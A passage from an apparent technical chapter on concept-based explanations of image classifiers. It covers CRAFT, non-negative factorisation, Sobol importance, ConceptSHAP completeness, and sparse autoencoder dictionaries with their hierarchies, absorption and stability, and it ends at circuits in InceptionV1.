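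The CRAFT paper gives a less convincing reason for averaging over positions, claiming that ICE treats grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. But ICE puts all positions in one table and learns a single set of directions for them, so two patches of grass with the same activations get the same concept wherever they are.

Step 6 addresses a problem with late layers. As a network separates the classes, it gradually merges the activations of all images in a class, so patterns that earlier layers keep apart can end up in one concept. The recursion can split "parachute" concepts that combine several things, but this leaves more concepts for someone to look at.

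Step 7 requires the derivative of each concept's amount with respect to the activations. NMF finds the amounts over many rounds of adjustment, and tracing the derivative through all of them would be slow. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which differentiates the conditions that the final solution has to meet. In the example with stripes and grass, the amount of stripes in a patch with activations (a₁, a₂, a₃) is (10a₁ − 6a₂ + 18a₃)/46, as long as both amounts are positive. Raising the second channel by 1 therefore lowers the amount of stripes by about 0.13, because the amount of grass rises and explains more of the third channel, which leaves less for stripes to explain. With these derivatives, Grad-CAM or any other gradient-based method can trace a concept back to the pixels.

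In one example from the paper, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map highlighted an area without explaining the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". These presumably influenced the prediction because many training photographs of shovels show people clearing snow. CRAFT finds only directions in activation space, so the names are people's guesses from looking at the image crops.

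### Whether CRAFT helped people predict the classifier

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with an existing benchmark in which participants study images together with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predict its answers for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of participants who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The three tasks used a classifier of huskies and wolves with a known bias, fossil leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and images of red foxes and kit foxes.

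| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On the husky and wolf images, participants with CRAFT correctly predicted the classifier's output 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those without explanations. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over a plain gradient map is too small to mean much.

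On the foxes, participants with CRAFT were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those without explanations. The paper says only that no method beat the baseline, but every concept method did worse than no explanation, and 52% is close to guessing. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents concepts as a possible remedy for heat maps, which were enough to find biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. CRAFT followed the same pattern in the benchmark, helping most with the simple bias and failing on the complex errors.

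A separate study tested the recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants looked for the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. The experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% with the original concepts to 74.8% with the sub-concepts, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The other participants' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043).

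Participants also saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the recursion than it appears, because the crop came from the sub-concept and any smaller group of similar crops would probably look like a better match. A fairer comparison would have used sub-concepts of the same size from the original layer.

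### Measuring the importance of a concept

A concept can be useful for reconstructing activations without affecting the decision. Grass may account for much of what a layer computes from a photograph of a St Bernard yet contribute nothing to the class score. Fel and colleagues measure a concept's importance by applying ordinary attribution methods to the concept amounts in U instead of to pixels. Any method that scores pixels can then score concepts, and insertion and deletion tests can add or remove concepts instead of image regions.

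The simplest measure of a concept's importance is the gradient, which is how fast the score rises as the amount of the concept increases. TCAV uses only the gradient's sign. Suppose the gradient is 2.5 for stripes and 0.7 for grass in every patch. In a patch with 0.2 units of stripes and 3 units of grass, stripes add 0.5 to the score and grass adds 2.1, so ranking the concepts by gradient wrongly puts stripes first. Multiplying each gradient by the amount of its concept gives the correct order.

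CRAFT uses the *total Sobol index*, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number M between 0 and 1 and records how much the output Y varies:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

M_∼i is the set of random numbers for all concepts except i. The numerator is the average variation that remains when these are fixed and only concept i changes. The index includes concept i's interactions with the other concepts, which a single gradient does not capture.

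When only linear steps follow, a concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For the patch with one unit of each concept, the index is 6.25/6.74 = 0.93 for stripes and 0.07 for grass. Squaring exaggerates the gap, since the contributions are 78% and 22% of the score. It also removes the sign, so the index for grass would still be 0.07 if grass lowered the score by 0.7. A concept with a high Sobol index therefore has a large effect on the class score, but may raise or lower it.

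In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. Part of this advantage may arise because computing Sobol indices, like running the test, involves reducing the amounts of concepts and measuring the effect.

For the last layer, Fel and colleagues prove that four measures rank the concepts in the best possible order for insertion and deletion: gradient times amount, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one concept at a time) and RISE (averaging over random masks). Each concept adds a fixed contribution to the score, so the best order runs from the largest contribution to the smallest, and all four measures recover it. The Sobol index is not one of the four because it can rank a concept with a strong negative effect first. The proof covers only the ranking and would hold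 even if the directions in the dictionary were meaningless.

Importance scores for single images can also show how a classifier's evidence varies within a class, which an average over the whole class would hide. For "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In others, the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly. Its errors included an orange with a similar peel and a cathedral roof shaped like a lemon wedge.

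### When the contributions stop adding up

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for an exact split. The concepts' contributions add up if every step from their amounts to the class score only multiplies by fixed weights, adds terms together or adds constants. Inserting a concept, removing it, and multiplying its amount by the gradient then all give the same value for its contribution. The condition holds for the raw class score but not for the probability, because the scaling that makes the class probabilities add up to 1 is nonlinear.

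Suppose instead that a later layer subtracts 2 from the patch's score and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is then 1.2 for the complete patch, 0.5 for stripes alone and 0 for grass alone. The usual measures now disagree:

| Measure | Stripes | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert into an empty patch | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Remove from the complete patch | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
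| Gradient times amount | 2.50 | 0.70 | 3.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

Only the last two add up to the output, and they divide the joint effect of stripes and grass differently.

Kůr and colleagues measured the size of the problem in a ResNet-50. The sums had essentially no error for four kinds of dictionary with linear reconstruction. When a small neural network before the final layer turned 50 concepts back into activations instead, the sums were typically off by 2.4 for insertion, 4.5 for removal and 0.09 for gradient times amount. The 0.09 is weak evidence that gradient times amount is reliable, because this measure always adds up in a ReLU network without constant terms. With constant terms, it can be the furthest off, as the table shows.

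The paper also proves an upper limit on these errors. In the experiments the limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it offers little practical assurance.

This makes it hard to choose a layer. In tests by Fel and colleagues, dictionary quality and importance measurement were both best near the end of a ResNet50. But CRAFT's recursion relies on the assumption that separate patterns have merged there. An analyst who moves to an earlier layer to separate them loses the exact split.

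### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Even if every concept on a list is important, the list may leave out most of the evidence. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can restore. They train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations and pass the result through the rest of the classifier. The completeness score is

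$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts}-\text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{chance}}$$

If a classifier with 50 equally common classes is right 90% of the time, and 80% of the time when it uses only the concepts, η is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.89, where 0.02 is the accuracy of random guessing.

*ConceptSHAP* divides this total among the concepts with Shapley values. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains either a circle or a cross but not both, and each shape appears in half of the images. Knowing whether one shape is present is no better than guessing, so η is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for the pair. ConceptSHAP gives each concept 0.5. TCAV would probably miss both, because adding a circle raises the class score when there is no cross and lowers it when there is one. About half the gradients are therefore positive, as they would be for a random concept.

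Yeh and colleagues also search directly for concepts with high completeness, favoring those that resemble their nearest image patches and differ from each other. They tested the search on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. When participants were shown the patches closest to each concept, they identified all five shapes with this method, but averaged 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. The other methods were at a disadvantage because they had no information about which shapes affected the output.

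On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the search started with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. One of them, grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A method that treats each class separately, such as ACE or CRAFT, would have to find grass three times, and someone would then have to notice that the three concepts were the same.

Concepts can have high completeness even if the classifier doesn't use them. If a layer has 512 channels, 512 random directions will almost certainly preserve all of its information, and a flexible network can learn to recover the activations from them. Completeness is therefore informative only when the number of concepts is small. It also counts how many labels are correct rather than how many match the classifier's output, so we can learn little from it about the classifier's mistakes.

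The score isn't comparable with MCD's completeness score, which is based on the class's weights rather than on accuracy.

### Reconstruction error and missing evidence

For a linear output layer, the error in the class score can't exceed the length of the activations missing from the reconstruction multiplied by the length of the class's weight vector. Kůr and colleagues prove a version of this limit for more general networks. A perfect reconstruction therefore leaves out no evidence, but a poor one may or may not leave some out.

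Both cases are possible with stripes and grass, where the class weights have a length of 1.12:

| Patch | Reconstruction | Length of missing part | Largest possible score error | Actual score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 1), from k-means | 2.24 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| (7, 4, 0) | (1, 3, 3), from factorisation | 6.78 | 7.61 | 0.1 |

The second reconstruction is three times worse, but the part it misses barely affects this class. In the ResNet-50, the actual error was about a quarter of the theoretical maximum just before the final layer, and about a tenth one step earlier, where errors at different positions partly cancel. These ratios hardly changed with the number of concepts (from 5 to 50) or the type of dictionary.

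So the large reconstruction errors in the comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF probably exaggerate how much evidence is missing, but something important could still be missing. A rare watermark might account for very little of the activations and still determine how a few images are classified. The safest practice is to calculate the missing part's contribution to the class score, which is the last term in ICE's formula, and report it next to the concepts. If the concepts add 1.2 to a score and the missing part adds 2.0, the explanation has failed for that image.

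### Choosing the number of concepts

Using more concepts allows a better reconstruction. With three concepts for the three-channel example, NMF could use one per channel and reproduce every patch exactly without having found stripes or grass. With only one concept, the best direction for a striped patch, a grassy patch and a mixed one is about (0.8, 3.0, 2.6), which blends the two patterns. Reconstruction error can show that one concept is too few, but it can't show when to stop adding concepts.

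When the number of concepts increases by one, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another. NMF recomputes all its concepts, so going from five to six may change the original five. NMF therefore doesn't guarantee that other photographs will divide into ever smaller parts as neatly as those of the gymnast did. CRAFT's recursion partly avoids this problem because it splits one concept and leaves the rest unchanged.

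Even with a fixed number of concepts, NMF can have several equally good answers. Suppose every striped patch in the data contains at least as much grass as stripes. A dictionary of grass and "stripes with grass", whose direction is (1, 3, 3), then reproduces the data as well as one of grass and stripes. The two give different explanations of a patch with one unit of stripes and two of grass:

| Dictionary | First concept | Grass | Total |
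|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Stripes with grass, and grass | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

With the second dictionary, grass gets half as much credit, and the rest goes to a concept that most people would name "stripes". An analyst using this dictionary would underestimate how much the classifier relies on the background, even though both explanations reconstruct the activations perfectly and add up to the right score. A few patches with stripes but no grass would distinguish the two dictionaries, because the second could reconstruct them only with a negative amount of grass.

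NMF programs usually fix W and solve for U, then fix U and solve for W, and repeat. Each step is easy, but the result can depend on the starting point, as with k-means, so it is worth running the factorisation several times. If the right number of concepts is also uncertain, it makes sense to trust only the concepts that reappear when the factorisation uses slightly more or fewer of them.

### Networks with negative activations

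NMF suits CNNs that use ReLU, but vision transformers and some newer CNNs can have negative activations. One option is to replace the negative values with zero before the factorisation, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes for NMF in general. This discards information that the classifier may use. With the weights from the earlier example, activations of (1, −2, 3) score 3.7, but setting the −2 to zero lowers the score to 3.5, so no concept can account for the 0.2 that the negative value contributed.

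Giving each channel two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part, would keep all the information. The activations become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0), and the score is still 3.7 if the second set uses the original weights with their signs flipped. But this doubles the table's width, and a pattern that raises some channels and lowers others has to be recognised across both halves.

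A third option is to allow negative numbers in the concept directions but not in the amounts of each concept in a patch. Two concepts can still cancel each other in some channels, which is part of why PCA is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders take this approach and limit the cancellation by activating only a few concepts at a time.

Splitting the score exactly into concept contributions also takes more care in a transformer. In the original design, the output layer uses a single extra vector, the class token, instead of an average over the image's patches. The class token combines information from all the patches through many nonlinear steps. As a result, contributions still add up for concepts found in the class token just before the output layer, but not for concepts found in the patches. However, only the patch concepts have positions in the image. CRAFT's crops help because each crop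 has its own class token, so the examples can show what a concept looks like without a grid of positions.

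## Large dictionaries of visual features and their hierarchies

A factorisation with ten or fifty concepts can describe one class fairly well, but a network that recognises 1,000 classes probably responds to thousands of patterns. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of that size for all classes at once. It usually has several times as many entries as the layer has channels, so they need grouping again before a person can read an explanation built from them.

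### More features than channels

A layer with n channels has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap and only a few features are present at a time. The hypothesis that networks do this, called *superposition*, would explain why single channels often respond to several unrelated patterns.

Suppose a layer has two channels and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for stripes, (−0.5, 0.87) for grass and (−0.5, −0.87) for sky. Each feature's value is the dot product of the activations and its direction, or zero if that is negative.

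| Patch contains one unit of | Activations | Stripes | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes and grass | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, it is recovered correctly. If two are present, the right features are recovered but at half their amounts, and if three are present, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most patches.

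### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns a vector of activations x into an amount for every dictionary entry, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from these amounts:

$$z=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here b is an offset, W_enc computes one score per entry, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Factorisation has to solve for the amounts patch by patch, while a trained encoder computes them in one step.

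Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compare the two most common versions of σ. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive score, and its loss includes a penalty on the amounts. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest scores and needs no penalty:

$$L_{\text{ReLU}}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,\qquad L_{\text{top-}k}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

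Suppose a patch contains 2.0, 0.6 and 0.1 units of three features whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With λ = 0.2, the ReLU loss is smallest at 1.9, 0.5 and 0, because the penalty lowers each amount by λ/2, stopping at zero. Top-k with k = 2 drops the third feature and keeps the other two at 2.0 and 0.6, without shrinkage, but it allows the same number of features for a patch of blank sky as for a patch of crowded street.

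Recent dictionaries for vision models have roughly 6,000 to 16,000 entries. Often 64 of them are active for a single image, more than the fifty units a person can follow. An explanation of a whole class may involve many more.

Sometimes selecting entries is enough, without grouping them. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, looked for the traits that set an insect species apart. They kept the entries that made up a larger share of the activity in that species than in its whole genus, and had a language model describe the marked body parts. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images. This selection works only if the relevant entries can be identified from the question.

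### Grouping the entries

Researchers can group entries by the angle between their decoder directions. This requires no images and can reveal near-duplicates. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports clusters of animal faces and of spatial features such as "underneath" in a dictionary for DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. But the angle between two entries is the same whichever comes first, so it can't show that "tennis" is more general than "tennis racket".

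Co-activation can. If p is a possible parent and c a possible child, the strength of the link is the share of the child's total activity that occurs while the parent is active:

$$C_{pc}=\frac{\sum_{x:\,p,\,c\text{ active}}a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,c\text{ active}}a_c(x)}$$

Suppose "tennis racket" is active in four photographs, with activations of 6, 3, 2 and 1. If "tennis" is active in all but the last, the strength is (6 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.92. The strength in the other direction is probably much lower, because many tennis photographs show no racket. This difference identifies "tennis" as the parent.

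Training can also build a hierarchy into the dictionary. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, reconstruct the same activations several times, using a different number of dictionary entries each time. One version uses only the first 96 entries, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary, which pushes general features into the earliest entries. Another version selects from the whole dictionary each time, using the 64 entries that activate most strongly, then the top 128, and so on.

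A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks a dictionary entry, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next entry to fit what remains. H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy of 361 general entries, each with 16 specific entries under it. EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into fixed groups and penalises activity more heavily in the larger groups.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Researchers had mostly judged these hierarchies by picking out good examples. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, instead set out seven requirements and a measure for each:

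| Requirement | Tennis example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | "Tennis" is a recognisable concept | Similarity of the images that activate the feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" | Share of pairs where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" belong together | Average similarity between the children's top images |
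| Activation implication | If "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" | Share of the child's images where the parent is active |
| Activation dominance | Evidence for "tennis" is at least as strong as for "tennis serve" | Share of images where the parent's amount is at least the child's, when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" usually appears with a more specific feature | Share of the parent's images where at least one child is active |
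| Conditional correlation | Stronger evidence for the racket comes with stronger evidence for tennis | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when a child is active |

The first two measures both use the *monosemanticity score*. With ã_i for a feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and e_i for the vision model's vector for that image, the score is

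$$s_m=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_i\tilde a_j\,\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_i\tilde a_j}$$

A feature that responds only to rackets should score higher than one that responds to anything related to tennis. Grandien and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's class hierarchy and found that the child scored higher than its parent in 94% of pairs. They expect this pattern, called activation dominance, to hold only on average, because a racket can be clearly visible even when it is unclear whether the sport is tennis or squash.

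Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They used activations from DINOv2, from CLIP, which converts images and captions into comparable vectors, and from Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images. Each dictionary had about 6,144 entries, with 64 active at a time. H-SAE has its own hierarchy. For the other five, they linked two features if the co-activation strength was at least 0.9, then removed redundant links, very small groups and features with too many children.

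The table shows the size of the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The ordinary top-k autoencoder does surprisingly well for a method with no built-in levels. About a third of its features form a hierarchy, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. But parent and child features activate with inconsistent strengths, and a parent is often active without any of its children. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

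H-SAE is designed so that parent and child features consistently activate together, but the children are rarely more specific than their parents, and many have no recognisable meaning. For instance, the children of a feature for kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to either.

The hierarchy for matching pursuit is empty because the method subtracts each feature it picks before scoring the rest. Suppose "tennis" points along (1, 0), "tennis racket" along (0.8, 0.6), and an image has activations (2, 1). The scores are 2.0 for tennis and 2.2 for the racket, so matching pursuit picks the racket first. Subtracting it leaves (0.24, −0.32), and the score for tennis falls to 0.24. Similar features therefore rarely appear together, so no features are linked by co-activation.

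Nested sparsity produced the only deep hierarchy. In one branch, chickens appeared under "birds", and roosters, hens and eggs appeared under chickens. Angels were also under "birds", presumably because of their wings. Another branch grouped swimming pools and billiards tables under "pool", which makes sense only because CLIP learned from captions.

Much of this depth may be repetition. Around 1,700 features in the nested-sparsity hierarchy, about half of the total, had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling, based on the images that activate each feature. Specificity also rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all after that.

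The results were similar for all three vision models, which suggests the training methods are the main obstacle. However, none of the three is a classifier, so the hierarchies organise what a model represents without showing what determines a decision.

### How absorption damages hierarchies

Training for sparsity encourages *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over the role of its general parent and the parent becomes inactive. Suppose tennis photographs share a direction t, and a visible racket adds a perpendicular direction r, both of length 1. An autoencoder can describe a photograph with a racket as one unit of t and one of r, for a total of 2. It can also learn a single "racket" entry that points along t + r and use 1.41 units of it. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the single entry has a lower sparsity penalty. In a top-k autoencoder, using one entry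 instead of two leaves room for another feature.

As a result, "tennis" is inactive in the photographs with rackets, which also hides the link between the two features. In the earlier example, if "tennis" is inactive only in the photograph with the strongest racket, the co-activation strength falls from 0.92 to 6/12 = 0.5, far below the threshold. The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues measured therefore exclude, by construction, the worst cases of absorption, so their activation implication scores can't be used to estimate how common absorption is.

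They also describe a *soft* form, in which both features stay active but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. For example, if the activations are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for racket (the child) and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for tennis (the parent), activation implication is perfect, but activation dominance is 1/3 and the correlation is −1. The correlation is better evidence because dominance is meaningful only if both features' activations are on the same scale. Every autoencoder had many parents with negative correlations, although its average correlation was positive. The Matryoshka versions reduced ordinary absorption but not the soft form.

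Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them. Another remedy is to store only the difference between a child and its parent. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) represents a cat as "animal", plus what distinguishes mammals from other animals, plus what distinguishes cats from other mammals. The method looks for a path down from the top of the hierarchy, so "cat" can't replace "animal". It identified concepts more accurately than methods without a hierarchy, but it needs the hierarchy in advance and can't discover an unexpected shortcut.

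Zhang and colleagues show that ReLU features cannot isolate some children, even when several features are combined. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so features that are all active at two points are also active everywhere between them. If a child's examples lie at 0 and 4 on a line and an example of the parent that is outside the child lies at 2, any combination of features that includes 0 and 4 also includes 2.

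Grouping features can correct much of the error that absorption causes when explaining a class score. Suppose only a linear layer follows, and without absorption "tennis" adds 1.0 to the score and "tennis racket" adds 0.4. With absorption, "tennis" adds 0 and "tennis racket" adds 1.4. The group's total is 1.4 in both cases. However, absorption makes the group hard to find because it removes the co-activation that would reveal it.

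### Checking features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether features correspond to things people have labelled, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries, on CLIP and DINOv2 activations.

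One concept can be split among several entries, so they match each concept to a small group:

1. Choose the entry whose active images best match the images with the label.
2. Remove the images it covers from those still to be matched.
3. Choose the entry that best matches the remaining images.
4. Stop when another entry no longer improves the overall match, or after three entries.

The overall match is the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct images divided by the number of active images plus the number of labelled ones. Suppose six photographs show a striped belly. One entry is active in three of them, and another is active in two of the others and in a photograph without one. Their separate scores are 6/9 = 0.67 and 4/9 = 0.44, and their combined score is 10/12 = 0.83. Groups matched the labels better than single entries for every kind of autoencoder, though all scored well below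 a classifier trained directly on the labels.

A match can still come from the background, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as a solid belly to a striped one. Suppose that across 100 pairs of original and edited images, the "striped" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, an average change of 0.35, while the "solid" group switches on in 10 and off in 30, an average change of −0.20. The score is the difference, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. For the COCO dataset, they only removed objects.

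Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With top-k autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, most types got worse at responding to edits above about 512 to 1,024 entries. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, although the best size probably depends on how varied the images are.

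They also ran every measure on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. Their own two measures dropped clearly, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely changed. This is a reason for caution about Grandien and colleagues' results, which rely on that score. Comparing a parent with its child is a different use of the score, but the ImageNet check supports that use only for human-made classes, not for learned features.

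Like the FIXScore, these tests don't involve a classifier, and a feature for an unlabelled watermark would get no credit.

### Changing features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how features affect the decisions of a ConvNeXt classifier that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a ReLU autoencoder with 8,192 entries on the classifier's last block of activations, which has 7 by 7 positions, and chose eight features by hand, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Each test used the 50 patches where the feature was strongest.

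| Change | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The features mark areas that matter to the classification, but no single feature determines it. The comparison with random patches somewhat favors the features, since a random patch may show mostly sky. A random patch on the aircraft itself would be a harder test.

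Removing a feature has a tiny effect, which Sharma attributes to the evidence being spread over many features. The autoencoder's settings may also have contributed. Its dictionary reproduces 99.8% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 89% for a sparse top-k autoencoder on DINOv2 in Fel and colleagues' tests. Such a close fit suggests that many entries are active at once, each with a small share of the evidence, but Sharma doesn't report how many. Removing whole groups of related features, which Sharma proposes as future work, would show whether the "landing gear" features matter as a group.

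### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two quite different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the entries of the two dictionaries to make them as similar as possible, then averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A top-k autoencoder with 2,000 dictionary entries, trained on DINOv2 activations, scored 0.54. As a first approximation, they take a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return and half are new. It could equally mean that every concept returns in a distorted form.

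Their remedy, the *archetypal autoencoder*, builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations:

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

Each row of D is a direction, computed as a weighted average of the cluster centres in C plus a small deviation, Λ. C contains 32,000 centres from k-means, and the weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, centres at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the direction (2.5, 1.5) before any deviation. The stability score rose to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction.

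*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this gain arises because both runs began with the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were alike before training. With random starts, archetypal dictionaries converged about half as fast as ordinary top-k ones. The code that Fel and colleagues print supports the objection. It initially sets every direction to one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start from the same dictionary.

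*Ablating Archetypes* also criticises cosine similarity. Directions far from the origin can look similar even when they differ in the ways that matter. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their values in the second channel have opposite signs.

The objection doesn't apply to Fel and colleagues' other results. They made collages of four objects and checked whether each object got its own dictionary entry. For DINOv2, the archetypal version was right 94 to 95% of the time and the top-k version 81%. The top-k version barely did better than always answering "absent", which would be right 80% of the time because each collage contains only four of the 20 possible objects.

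Instability may not affect the whole dictionary. In language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large set of features reappeared across runs, while a smaller set was unstable. When the language model itself was random, the stable set nearly vanished, although some features could still look meaningful. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between runs after a different change to training, also in a language model. For image models, as with factorisation, it is safest to trust only features that reappear from different starting points.

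### Compared with a small factorisation

Fel and colleagues compared autoencoders with two variants of non-negative factorisation that can handle DINOv2's negative activations. All had 2,000 entries, with about 200 active per patch:

| Method | Variation reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93, with shared starting points |
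| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

The autoencoders reproduce much more of what the layer computes than a short list does, and they can find details that the list would merge or miss. A 16,000-entry dictionary for DINOv2 included one feature for the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers. All classes share one dictionary, as in Yeh and colleagues' search for concepts.

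Training a large dictionary takes considerable data and computation. The dictionary for DINOv2 was trained on 250 million patches in each of 50 rounds, while a factorisation of one class can work with a few hundred images. Thousands of concepts also need further grouping, which ten do not, and the choice of grouping method affects the explanation as much as the dictionary does. For a single suspicious class, a small factorisation is usually the better first step. A large dictionary is more useful when the suspected cue is rare or appears in many classes, provided that the analyst then removes the whole group of features and checks that the score changes.

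## How networks build textures, shapes and objects from edges

Analysts usually form superpixels, concepts and groups of dictionary entries by putting similar things together. A network also combines features to compute its answer, but they don't have to be similar. K-means would group wheels with other wheels, whereas a channel that responds to cars combines wheels with windows, which look different but appear in a typical arrangement. The weights specify these combinations, so researchers can read the weights, change them and check whether the output changes as expected.

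In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weights between them a *circuit*. They studied InceptionV1, a CNN also called GoogLeNet. Most features in their circuits are *units*, meaning single channels of a layer.

### Edges, curves and cars

A very small edge filter has three weights, −1, 0 and 1. At each pixel it subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The following row of pixels crosses a white stripe on a dark background:

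| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| Right minus left | | 160 | 160 | −160 | −160 | |
| After ReLU | | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 | |

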